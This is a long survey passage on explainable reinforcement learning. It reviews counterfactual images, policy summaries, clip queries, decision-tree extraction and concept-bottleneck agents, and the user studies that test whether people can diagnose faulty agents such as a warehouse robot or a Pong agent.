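The earlier method, which helped 27 of 30 people find the flawed agent, mostly produced images that were false as counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues suggest that it helped because it is good at separating what affects the action from what doesn't, so an object the agent can't see stays where it is. This is enough to reveal a blind spot, but a supervisor who expected the agent to move right in the situation shown in one of the images would usually be wrong.

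*GANterfactual-RL* treats the task as translation between kinds of picture, much as existing networks turn a photo of a horse into one of a zebra and leave the field behind it alone. It sorts recorded states by the action the agent chose, and trains a generator G to redraw a state from one group so that it looks as if it belongs to another. A second network, the discriminator, judges whether the result looks real and guesses which action goes with it. To discourage needless changes, the training also penalises the generator if translating the picture back does not restore the original:

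L_rec = E ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

Here a is the original action, a′ is the new one, and E is the average over the training data. The method needs only recordings of states and actions, not the agent's weights. However, training uses the discriminator's prediction of the action rather than the agent's actual output. This may be one reason why, across five agents, 30% to 54% of the images still failed to produce the intended action.

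### Three Pacman agents with different aims

Most agents that disappoint their users have no blind spots, but they may pursue the wrong goal, for example because of a mistyped reward. Huber and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images help people recognize this problem by training three Pacman agents on different rewards. One had the game's normal scoring, in which catching blue ghosts earns the most points. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned a point for every step it survived.

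Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play. Some saw only the original image and the agent's action. Others also had a slider that gradually turned the image into a counterfactual one, made by either the earlier method or the new one. All participants then picked from a list of six objects the ones that mattered most to the agent's strategy, and scored a point for each agent they got right.

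The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the earlier method's images and 1.65 with the new ones. Scores with the new images were significantly higher than those without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and those with the earlier method's images (p = 0.038), but still averaged only 55% of the maximum.

The groups were also not quite comparable. The team recruited 30 people for each and excluded those who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or rushed. That left 30 people in the group without counterfactuals, 28 in the group with the earlier method's images and only 23 in the group with the new ones. The first criterion could not exclude anyone from the group without counterfactuals, so the people left in the group with the new images may have been more diligent.

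For each pair of agents, the participants then chose which one they would want to play for them if they needed points, and which if they needed to survive. Seeing counterfactuals made no significant difference to these choices. The agent rewarded for surviving lasted about 6,490 steps on average but scored only 944 points, while the agent with normal scoring lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. Someone who correctly saw that an agent avoided ghosts could still assume that a long life brings a high score. To choose well, participants also had to know how taking risks affects the score. A supervisor who has worked out what a robot is trying to do could similarly misjudge it if she doesn't know how well its strategy works in her building.

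Both image methods have so far generated images of Atari games, which have flat colours and simple shapes. Olson and colleagues leave open whether theirs would work in other visual settings, and a realistic camera view of a warehouse contains far more detail that a generated image could get wrong. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) still describes counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as limited to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari.

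### What the surroundings should have been

Many people who need an explanation of an agent's behaviour can't change its policy, but they can change its surroundings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations designed for these people. The user names the action they expected, and the program draws the surroundings in which the agent would have taken it. If a robot drives past a pallet because the pallet is the wrong colour, the picture shows the pallet in a colour that would have made the robot stop.

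The method builds on DreamerV3, a framework in which the agent learns a world model, a network that estimates Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. This forward model can already predict what would follow from a different action. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, trained on the same recordings in reverse order, which estimates Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ), the probability of each previous state given the action and the state that followed.

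Suppose the user expected the robot to turn right. The forward model predicts what the robot would have seen after the turn. The reverse model starts from that view and generates the scene that would have come before it. The program shows this scene next to the real one. It does not check that the policy would turn right in the generated scene. It relies on the recordings, in which the agent presumably turned right in similar scenes. Singh and colleagues report no test like the one that exposed the weak Space Invaders images.

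One study tested counterfactual explanations on 70 people, using a simulated robot that makes coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava or milk straight from a cow. The researchers trained four agents, each in a world that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object and recorded how the agent went wrong. All participants saw a video of the run and four snapshots from it. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants named the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

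| What the experimenters did | With explanation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved a needed object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked a needed object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a needed object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All the differences are statistically significant. The explanations didn't slow people down, since both groups took a little over three and a half minutes per scenario. People who had explanations reported less mental effort and more trust, though the added trust may not be a good thing, because the agent had gone wrong in every scenario they saw.

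The study's design favoured the explanations in ways the percentages do not show. The agent was trained in a room that never changed, so the generated picture of what it expected largely shows the room before anyone altered it. Participants given explanations could therefore compare two pictures, while the other group never saw the original room. A photograph of the training room might have helped just as much, without a world model. The researchers also included a snapshot from the moment the agent left its best route, a moment that a user with a long recording would have to find alone.

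The hardest scenario was the one most like the blue lamp. The recipe didn't need the missing object, but the agent's behaviour depended on it, perhaps because it had served as a landmark. Even with the explanation, 73% of people failed to identify the missing object as the cause. They may have assumed that an object with no part in the task couldn't affect the robot's behaviour. A supervisor has to give up that assumption to diagnose this kind of fault.

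If the diagnosis is right, the obvious remedy for a lay user is to put the object back, although the robot would still fail the next time somebody moved it. Singh and colleagues suggest that people could correct an agent's behaviour in this way but did not test it.

### Trying a different action

A changed state can also be correct but have no practical use. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) gives the example of a car crash that would have been avoided if the car had been in the lane to its left or right. Another vehicle already occupied the left lane, so the car could only have moved right, but a picture of the car safely in the left lane doesn't show this.

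Their program therefore takes the last few actions before a failure, in this case five, and uses an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to find small changes that would have prevented the crash. It favours changes that would also have worked if the other drivers had behaved differently. An agent in a highway simulator crashed in 247 of 1,000 drives, and the program found a way to avoid 89% of those crashes.

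In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) use the same simulator to show what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They force the agent to take its second-best action, let it drive on for seven steps and play the result beside what it actually did. In their first study, 115 people watched agents trained with different reward weights for speed, lane changes and driving in the right-hand lane, and judged which of two rewards had more weight for each agent. They were right 31% of the time when they saw only ordinary clips, 42% with the alternative outcomes, 45% with reward bars and 64% with both.

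The paper describes the results for each explanation alone as better than guessing. This is hard to reconcile with a choice between two rewards, where guessing would score 50%, unless the questionnaire offered another answer. The evidence for the advantage of combining the explanations is stronger, because a second study with 49 people found almost the same pattern. However, 53% of those people ranked the combination last of the three explanations.

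Forcing one action often reveals little, because a car that makes one unwanted lane change can steer back. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. Gajcin and Dusparic's program can already change several actions at once. They compared it with five simpler methods that change only one action before a crash. The program found a way to avoid 89% of the crashes, compared with 53% for the best simpler method, but the simpler methods also tried replacement actions at random instead of searching for good ones.

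## Policy summaries, queries and structured review of episodes

Saliency maps, reward bars and counterfactual images explain a moment that someone has already picked out. Finding that moment can be harder than explaining it. A warehouse robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, too many for its supervisor to watch. She can let a program choose what to show her, or search the recordings for situations where she suspects a fault. Either way, she then has to spot the fault in the recordings she reviews.

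### Letting the Q-values choose the clips

A policy summary is a short selection of clips that conveys how an agent behaves. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced HIGHLIGHTS, a method that many later studies build on, in 2018. It looks for states in which the choice of action matters most. As *From Actions to Words* (2025) sets out, the importance of a state s is the gap between the best and worst Q-values there:

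I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The program goes through simulated runs and keeps a fixed-length list of important states. When it finds a state more important than the least important one on the list, it replaces that one with the new state. It stores each state with the steps around it, so the viewer sees a short clip.

Suppose the warehouse robot passes through three states and the summary has room for one clip. As before, each step subtracts 1 from the robot's total reward and a collision subtracts a further 20.

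| State | Robot's Q-values | Importance | Correct Q-values | Correct importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aisle | Forward 6, back 4 | 2 | Forward 6, back 4 | 2 |
| Beside a shelf | Steer round 5, straight on −21 | 26 | Steer round 5, straight on −21 | 26 |
| Facing a glass door | Straight on 7, detour 6 | 1 | Straight on −21, detour 6 | 27 |

The program includes the shelf in the summary, so the supervisor watches the robot steer round it. The robot doesn't recognise the glass door and predicts that it can drive through, so it rates its options there as nearly equal. The door therefore gets the lowest score of the three states, although it is the most dangerous. A longer summary would hardly help, because in a full day's recording thousands of harmless states would rank above the door.

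The opposite error is easier to catch. If the robot mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, it will estimate a large penalty for driving over the shadow, and the summary may well include a clip of the robot swerving to avoid it.

If the robot hit the door in a recorded run, the supervisor can sort the runs by total reward and watch the worst ones. A summary is more useful for faults that haven't yet caused a visible failure. But HIGHLIGHTS uses the robot's Q-values to choose what to show her, so a fault in those values can also affect what she sees.

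A simpler problem is repetition, since a robot that passes the same shelf fifty times could fill the whole list with near-identical states. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces the listed state only if the new one is more important. This leaves room for less important but different situations.

### What people can learn from a summary

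The original HIGHLIGHTS study used three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. Its summaries helped people judge the agents' relative performance better than other ways of choosing clips did, according to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019). This is useful for deciding which agent to deploy, but ranking agents is a different task from diagnosing what is wrong with one.

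Sequeira and Gervasio also point out that selecting moments with the largest value gaps tends to produce clips of an agent at its best. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that two agents can look alike in their summaries because they handle the important moments in much the same way, even if one is far better overall. It proposes choosing moments that show where two policies diverge, which could also help a developer compare a policy before and after an update. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that the important states are not necessarily the ones an agent should aim for. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combines the clips with reward bars.

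Sequeira and Gervasio wanted summaries to reveal agents' limitations as well as their strengths, so they added criteria for choosing clips. They tested these summaries on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river. They built agents with known deficits and asked people to identify what each agent could and couldn't do from its summary. Rachum and colleagues call this study the closest precursor to their proposal for testing explanations on deliberately broken agents. Recognising a limitation brings a viewer closer to a diagnosis than ranking agents does, but it doesn't explain the limitation's cause.

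### Clips from unfamiliar places

An agent that always starts in the same place may follow almost the same path every time, in which case no selection of its recordings can show how it behaves elsewhere. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore run the agent in its training environment, stop it at a random point and let a separate exploration policy steer it somewhere new for a fixed number of steps. The original policy then takes over, and the viewer watches what the agent does.

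The exploration policy uses only ordinary moves, so the agent could reach every state in the clips. A generated image may show a state the agent could not reach, as with the Space Invaders and submarine pictures.

The team tested the method in a small grid world of four connected rooms, with participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Each participant watched ten clips and answered ten questions about what the agent would do if it started somewhere else. One group saw random clips, another saw clips containing the states in which the agent was most certain of its action, and the third saw clips of the agent in unfamiliar places. Selecting clips by certainty doesn't require Q-values.

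| Clips shown | Picked the agent's real behaviour from three videos | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Most certain | 15% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar places | 36% | 69% |

On the task with three videos, participants who saw clips from unfamiliar places did significantly better than the other groups, although each group had only ten people. But they chose the right video only 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and the other groups did far worse. Those groups had seen the agent do well in a familiar room, and one of the two wrong videos showed an agent succeeding in the new room. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. So genuine clips of a working agent can lead people to do worse than if they had guessed.

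The differences in predicting success or failure were not significant. The scores also look poor compared with always answering "failure". Each agent in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the questions covered all four. If they covered the rooms equally, that strategy would have been right 75% of the time.

Frost and colleagues wrote the exploration policy by hand, which is much easier in a grid world than in a real building. They also don't expect the method to help if the whole environment changes, for example if a new floor surface makes every turn slippery. If the simulator a robot trained in has no glass doors, the exploration policy can't lead the robot to one there.

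### Searching for a clip

Suppose the supervisor suspects that the robot misbehaves when a forklift is on its left. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that lets her search a library of recorded clips for that situation, which a summary or a random detour might not show her.

An expert first defines a set of predicates, statements that are either true or false in each frame, such as "the agent is in lane 1" or "the agent is behind another car". A program computes their values from the simulator's data, so nobody has to label the frames. The user then chooses from menus how the clip should start, how it should end, and what should change or stay the same in between.

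The system translates these choices into a version of linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events. In the driving simulator, a user might ask for clips in which the agent starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point is no longer behind one, and finishes in lane 4:

lane1 ∧ behind ∧ F(¬behind) ∧ F G(lane4)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from then on". The last part is true if the agent reaches lane 4 and stays there until the clip ends.

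To search the recordings, the system turns the formula into an automaton, a simple program that reads one frame at a time and signals when it has found a match. The system reads forward to find where a match ends, then backward to find where it starts. The search took about 0.2 seconds on average, less than the 1.2 seconds needed to build the automaton.

ASQ-IT requires neither Q-values nor access to the policy's weights, so in principle it could also work for a VLA that learned by copying demonstrations. But for a robot that relies on cameras, somebody would have to write a reliable detector for every predicate. ASQ-IT also searches only recorded episodes, so if a search for forklifts finds nothing, the supervisor still does not know how the robot would react to one.

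The team tested whether laypeople could understand the queries by recruiting 40 people and analysing the answers of 38. Participants matched queries to clips and written descriptions, choosing from four options each time. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose correctly. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The test shows that participants could read queries, but because they only chose between ready-made answers, it doesn't show that they would think of useful ones.

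### First guesses and final answers

In the second study, 13 graduate students used either ASQ-IT or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to diagnose a faulty driving agent. The researchers had built the agent from two policies. It drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then switched to a policy that tried to hit other cars. The students had to find what triggered the switch.

Participants first practised on another agent with a different trigger. Then they watched two clips of the faulty agent, were told that it was trying to collide with other cars, and suggested possible triggers. They used their system to check their ideas about this agent only after making these suggestions. Naming the exact trigger earned 3 points, or 2 if it was one of several suggestions. A partly correct answer earned 1 point.

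| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Had the exact trigger among their first ideas | 2 | 4 |
| Average score for first ideas | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Gave the exact trigger as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group started ahead but lost its lead when participants checked their ideas. Three of the four people who had thought of the exact trigger gave it up for a broader answer that was only partly correct. To confirm the exact trigger, they needed a clip of the agent above another car in a different lane, but they couldn't request one. The algorithm also tended to pick moments close to a crash and could leave out the earlier trigger. One participant said that even a hundred clips wouldn't help, because they needed to refute an idea and kept seeing the same behaviour.

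ASQ-IT let people test one condition at a time. One participant asked for clips that started with the agent in lane 2 above another car, and saw the agent begin to lose control. They then searched for clips with the agent above another car in any lane, and also checked whether lane 2 alone was enough. Another participant started with a mistaken theory about speed and reached the right answer after nine queries and 72 clips.

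ASQ-IT's advantage therefore appeared only after repeated checking. The HIGHLIGHTS group made better first guesses, but the students hadn't yet used either system on this agent, so those guesses are not evidence that HIGHLIGHTS clips reveal triggers. The practice task may have made a difference. HIGHLIGHTS users based their ideas on the combinations of lane and position they had seen there, while three ASQ-IT users suggested other things, such as speed or changing lanes. The groups may also have differed by chance, which could explain the final answers too, since four out of eight against one out of five is weak evidence.

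The menus also contained the answer, since users could select both "lane 2" and "above". Whoever writes the predicates has to anticipate the cause, at least roughly. For example, a warehouse supervisor can't search for a blue lamp if the menus list only aisles, shelves and forklifts. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users could start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression, then use queries to look at specific behaviours.

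### Answers in the form of rules

ASQ-IT returns clips that the user has to interpret. *Why? Why not? When?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) describes PolicyExplainer, which answers questions with rules instead. The system trains a decision tree, a branching series of tests on named features, to copy the policy's choices. In the paper's examples, the tree matched the policy at least 99% of the time.

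If the user asks why the agent took an action, the program shows the tests that lead to that action in the tree. If the user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program finds the most similar state in which it would have taken that action and shows the rules for both states. If the user asks when the agent takes an action, the program gives up to three rules that cover the most states.

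Mishra and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot that can carry two boxes but has learned to carry only one at a time. A user who doesn't know this sees it drive past a second box and asks why it didn't pick it up. The answer is that the robot keeps moving when it has room for one more box. If the user asks when it picks up boxes, the answer is that it does so only when it is carrying none. These rules describe the odd behaviour precisely, but a developer can't tell from them whether it comes from the reward, the training or a deliberate safety rule.

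Ten graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with an earlier system that gives written explanations. They rated PolicyExplainer's answers as easier to understand and more trustworthy. They took an average of 40 seconds to understand its answers to "why" questions, compared with 98 seconds for the written ones, excluding written explanations they gave up on. The times for "when" questions were almost the same. Three HIV researchers who tried PolicyExplainer on an agent that recommends drugs also found it easy to use.

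The study didn't measure whether participants could find faults. Good ratings are weak evidence that the answers would help them do so, as the Space Invaders study showed.

### Looking inside an agent's plans

Some agents plan by simulating several possible futures before each move. This produces a search tree, which branches from the current state through possible actions to the states they might lead to. The tree faithfully explains the agent's choice because the agent used it to choose, but it does not explain the networks that supplied its numbers.

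*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) used an agent of this type that plays a simple strategy game built in StarCraft II. Two players each defend two bases and buy buildings that produce soldiers. The agent ranks its possible actions, keeps the best 20, and considers up to ten opponent replies to each. One network, the transition function, predicts the resulting state. The agent repeats this process once more with fewer options, and then another network, the evaluation function, estimates each player's chances from the states reached.

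The agent assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the agent. Suppose action A gives the agent a 60% chance of winning against one reply and 30% against another, while B gives it 50% and 45%. The agent values A at 30% and B at 45%, so it chooses B. If the evaluation function wrongly turns the 30% into 70%, the agent values A at 60% and chooses it instead. Someone reading the tree could find the wrong number, which a person who only watched the game would not see.

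The tree can also show which network is at fault. In one branch, the agent predicted two soldiers of a type when its opponent could produce only one, which is an error in the transition function. In another, it predicted that it would win after its own base had fallen, which is an error in the evaluation function. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) is a case study of finding flaws in a planning agent this way. Because the tree is so large, Khanna and colleagues showed people only five of the 20 actions: the two best, the two worst and one from the middle.

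### After-action review

The US Army devised the after-action review to help soldiers learn from training exercises. Hospitals and emergency services use versions of it too. After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, adapts it for people who assess an agent. A facilitator leads one or more assessors through seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the rules of the domain.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
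3. For each decision under review, the facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen.
4. An assessor describes what did happen.
5. An assessor explains why it happened.
6. An assessor writes down what they learned from the decision.
7. After the last decision, an assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

Khanna and colleagues tested whether this routine helps people find faults in the strategy agent's search tree. The 65 participants had experience with such games but had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They knew the agent would lose and that their job was to find problems. All of them predicted what it would do at two points in the game, watched what it did, and then examined the same parts of its search tree.

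The 33 people in the review group described what the agent had done, why they thought it had made its decision, and what they would change. They went through the tree one row at a time, answered the same questions about each problem they found, and could label the problem. The other 32 described only what the agent had done, then marked problems in the tree in any order.

The tree contained ten known faults, all of which had arisen naturally in the agent's training. The researchers exaggerated nine of them because people in earlier trials rarely noticed the subtle ones. Participants got half the credit for marking the right place and half for describing the fault.

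| Average per person | Review group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Credit earned for the ten faults (recall) | 23% | 8% |
| Credit earned per report (precision) | 18% | 12% |

All three differences are statistically significant, although the difference in precision is only narrowly so (p = 0.046). Each of the ten faults was found by more people in the review group. The paper reports that they were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Their average recall was about three times as high.

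Even with the review, people missed most of the faults. On average, they earned credit equivalent to about 2.3 faults from 13 reports, compared with 0.8 from six in the other group. A developer who received these reports would learn of more real faults but would also have to sort through about twice as many unproductive reports, roughly eleven per person instead of five or six. Some of the unproductive reports would be repeats, because participants earned credit for each fault only once.

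The review group also spent significantly more time on both decisions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of this extra time from the effects of the questions, the fixed order or the labels. People who used labels about the agent's predictions, errors in counting or the rules of the game tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. The labels may have helped them see patterns, or people who understood the faults better may have written better labels.

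Most of the ten faults broke a rule of the game or contradicted another part of the tree. For instance, a base can't regain health, so any prediction that it does must be wrong. The researchers collected the faults by writing scripts to look for such errors and checking the results by hand. A developer who can state the rules could do the same without asking anyone to read a tree.

Human review is more useful when nobody can write the rules down. Khanna and colleagues give the example of someone who cares for a grandparent from a distance and has to decide when to follow an AI system's advice. They may recognise a bad prediction because they know the grandparent. The experiment provides less evidence about such cases because the researchers needed faults that they could mark as objectively right or wrong.

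Nobody in the study tried to repair the agent. If the transition function predicts soldiers that could not exist, a developer knows which network to retrain but not what went wrong in its training.

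## Policies rewritten as trees, rules and named concepts

PolicyExplainer takes its rules from a decision tree that copies a neural policy. A developer can also rewrite a whole policy in a form that a person can read, check and edit. The rewritten version can either explain the network, which still controls the robot, or replace it. An explanation may describe the network wrongly, but a developer who reads a replacement is reading the policy that controls the robot.

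### How VIPER copies a network

Each test in a decision tree policy compares one feature of the state with a cutoff, as *MAVIPER* (2022) explains. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduce VIPER, which trains such a tree to imitate a neural policy. They mainly wanted to prove that policies are safe, which is far easier for a tree than for a network. VIPER works as follows:

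1. The network controls the agent for a number of runs, and VIPER records the states it visits.
2. The network labels each state with the action it would take there.
3. VIPER draws a training set from all the labelled states, favouring those where a wrong action would cost most.
4. A standard algorithm builds a tree from this set.
5. The new tree controls the agent for the next runs, and VIPER repeats the process from step 2 with the states the tree visits.
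6. After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

The tree has to control the agent because the tree's mistakes lead to places where the network would never go. If the tree steers the warehouse robot too close to a shelf, the tree needs to learn what the network would do from there.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the reward the network expects if it follows its own policy, and the second term is the Q-value of the worst action. For a policy that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. If a network gives only probabilities for its actions, VIPER uses their logarithms as Q-values.

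Bastani and colleagues show that counting a policy's disagreements with the network is not enough to judge it. In a task they constructed, one policy disagrees at very few steps but earns nothing, because those steps determine the reward, while another disagrees far more often and earns almost the full reward. VIPER's trees were about a tenth of the size of those produced by DAGGER, an older method that treats all disagreements alike. The VIPER trees played Pong perfectly, although they received the positions of the ball and paddles as numbers rather than the screen image.

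### A tree with a visible error

Suppose VIPER produces this tree for the warehouse robot that turns towards a blue lamp:

- Is there an obstacle less than 1 metre ahead?
  - **Yes:** Is there more room on the left than on the right?
    - **Yes:** steer left.
    - **No:** steer right.
  - **No:** Is the robot at a junction?
    - **No:** drive straight on.
    - **Yes:** Is the blue lamp on the left?
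      - **Yes:** turn left.
      - **No:** turn right.

The last test is wrong, because the robot should turn towards the packing table, wherever the lamp is. A developer can see this without watching the robot run, and can replace the test with "Is the packing table on the left?" This edit repairs the fault if the tree controls the robot. If the network is still in control, the edit doesn't change the robot's behaviour, but the developer now has reason to suspect that the network relies on the lamp's position.

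Real trees are rarely this short. Bastani and colleagues call theirs relatively small because they have fewer than 1,000 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through a deep VIPER tree themselves, even though a computer can always list the tests behind an action. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

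### When the copy leaves out the fault

The tree above shows the fault only because VIPER happened to use the lamp for the last test. The lamp hung above the packing table throughout training, so "Is the lamp on the left?" and "Is the table on the left?" always had the same answer, and VIPER could equally have used the table. That tree would have agreed with the network in every recorded state and hidden the fault. If someone then moved the lamp, the tree would still turn towards the table, but the network would drive into a shelf.

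High agreement on recorded states, such as the 99% that PolicyExplainer's trees reached, doesn't rule this out. *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) calls it a critical flaw that a tree made by copying an agent's policy may only approximate it. The tree is most likely to differ from the policy in unfamiliar situations, where policies also tend to fail. A developer can reduce the risk by including runs in which the lamp and the table are apart, but must already suspect the lamp to do so.

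VIPER's weights can make the problem worse. In the earlier HIGHLIGHTS example, the robot's Q-values made the unrecognised glass door the least important of three states. If the robot visits all three equally often, the door makes up about 3% of the training set, compared with 49% if the Q-values were correct. Training therefore puts little weight on matching the network at the door, where the network is most wrong.

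Copying can also introduce new faults. Bastani and colleagues tested a tree for a simplified Pong in which the ball bounces off a wall instead of an opponent. They wrote the game's physics and the tree as one set of formulas, then used a program to search for a starting position in the upper half of the screen from which the ball would not come back up within 40 steps. The program found one. They removed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer, without changing the tree. The search covered only the tree, so it doesn't show whether the network had the same weakness. That wouldn't matter if the tree replaced the network, as they intended.

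### Agents that work with named concepts

A developer can avoid some of these problems by training a readable policy from the start. An ordinary decision tree is hard to train gradually because a small change to a cutoff either does nothing or flips the action. A differentiable decision tree replaces each yes-or-no answer with a weight between 0 and 1 for each branch, and the developer rounds the weights to yes or no after training. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose this kind of tree for their study because the explanation comes from the policy itself. Rounding can change some decisions, so the explanation is fully faithful only if the rounded tree controls the agent.

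Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead restrict what the policy can take into account. Their agents, called SCoBots, work in three stages:

image → objects → relations → action

The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position. The second applies functions that people chose in advance, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. In the third stage, a small network learns to choose actions from these relations alone. VIPER then copies the network into a decision tree that replaces it.

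The relations also keep the tree short. A tree that can test only one position at a time needs a long series of cutoffs to determine whether the ball is above the paddle, but a tree that receives the distance between them needs only one test. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, their tree-based agents did worse on six of nine Atari games.

### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

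Delfosse and colleagues traced the path through the decision tree for one moment in a game of Pong. The agent had chosen its move based on the vertical distance between its own paddle and its opponent's, and seemed largely to ignore the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames of play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

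Saliency maps for ordinary deep networks trained on the same game had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The team then hid the opponent's paddle but let the opponent keep playing, and both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play.

Hiding the paddle also gives the network a screen unlike any it has seen, which could itself cause problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes a variant called LazyEnemy, which keeps the paddle visible but holds it still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, so the paddle's height no longer indicates the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues report that their results with this variant also cast doubt on the saliency maps.

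To repair the fault, they removed the opponent from the list of objects, so that the agent could not use it, and trained again.

| Agent | Score in normal Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 16.4 | About the same as random play |
| SCoBot before the repair | 17.2 | About the same as random play |
| SCoBot after the repair | 17.5 | Still plays |
| Random play | −20.7 | |

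The scores are averages over three training runs. In the normal game, the repair made no noticeable difference to the score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have had no reason to make the repair. The repaired agents had also lost a few other concepts, such as colour, but losing these is unlikely to explain why they could play without seeing the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues describe the fault as previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the suspicion after training Pong agents against one opponent that followed the ball constantly and another that followed it only part of the time. That evidence came from how the agents performed, whereas the tree showed directly which quantity the agent was using, so the team could test and remove it.

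### Where removing or adding concepts goes wrong

The same approach had mixed results in other games. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 when the researchers removed the concepts they considered unimportant. They may have removed something the agent needed, or the drop may be due to variation between training runs. Either way, people can misjudge which concepts a policy needs.

The reward caused the problem in Skiing, because the agent has to pass between pairs of flags but learns how many it has passed only at the end. The named concepts made it easy to write a new reward. Delfosse and colleagues first added one based on the agent's distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. The final agents scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without the extra rewards and −4,336 for a human player.

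SCoBots also need to be given the objects in the game. The team read these from the game's memory, which is almost error-free. To test the effect of mistakes, they hid objects 5% of the time and added a few pixels of noise to their positions. Agents that kept the small network instead of copying it into a tree coped with these errors in every game the team tested except Kangaroo. A warehouse robot has no game memory, so it would need a camera-based detector for each object.

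The detector can also hide a fault. If it has learned to find the packing table by looking for the blue lamp, the tree will contain the sensible test "Is the packing table on the left?" but the robot will still follow the lamp. Developers who can't rebuild a policy around chosen concepts may instead try to name the features already in its network.

### Rules that override the network

*Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that leaves the network in control most of the time and overrules it in particular situations. LEGIBLE first records 600 runs and extracts rules from them. A positive rule describes when the policy takes an action, and a negative rule describes when it avoids one, meaning that the action has the lowest Q-value. A tool called LIME slightly changes a state's features to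 find which ones affect the policy's choice, and LEGIBLE favours rules that use those features. It keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of states.

One rule from a Pac-Man agent was:

avoid north ← no food to the north, wall to the north

This should hold in every direction, so LEGIBLE applies symmetries that a person has written down. In Pac-Man, it rotates each rule in 90-degree steps to get versions for east, south and west. In a driving simulator, it turns rules about changing to the left lane into rules about the right lane, and rules about one nearby car into rules about others.

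The program then runs the agent with each set of related rules enforced. If the applicable rules prescribe exactly one action, the agent must take it. Otherwise, the program blocks any action forbidden by a negative rule, and the agent takes the best remaining one. If the average reward rises significantly, the policy had probably learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in its mirror image. For example, the Pac-Man agent had learned to avoid walls in some directions only under additional conditions, and enforcing the simple rule in all four directions raised its reward.

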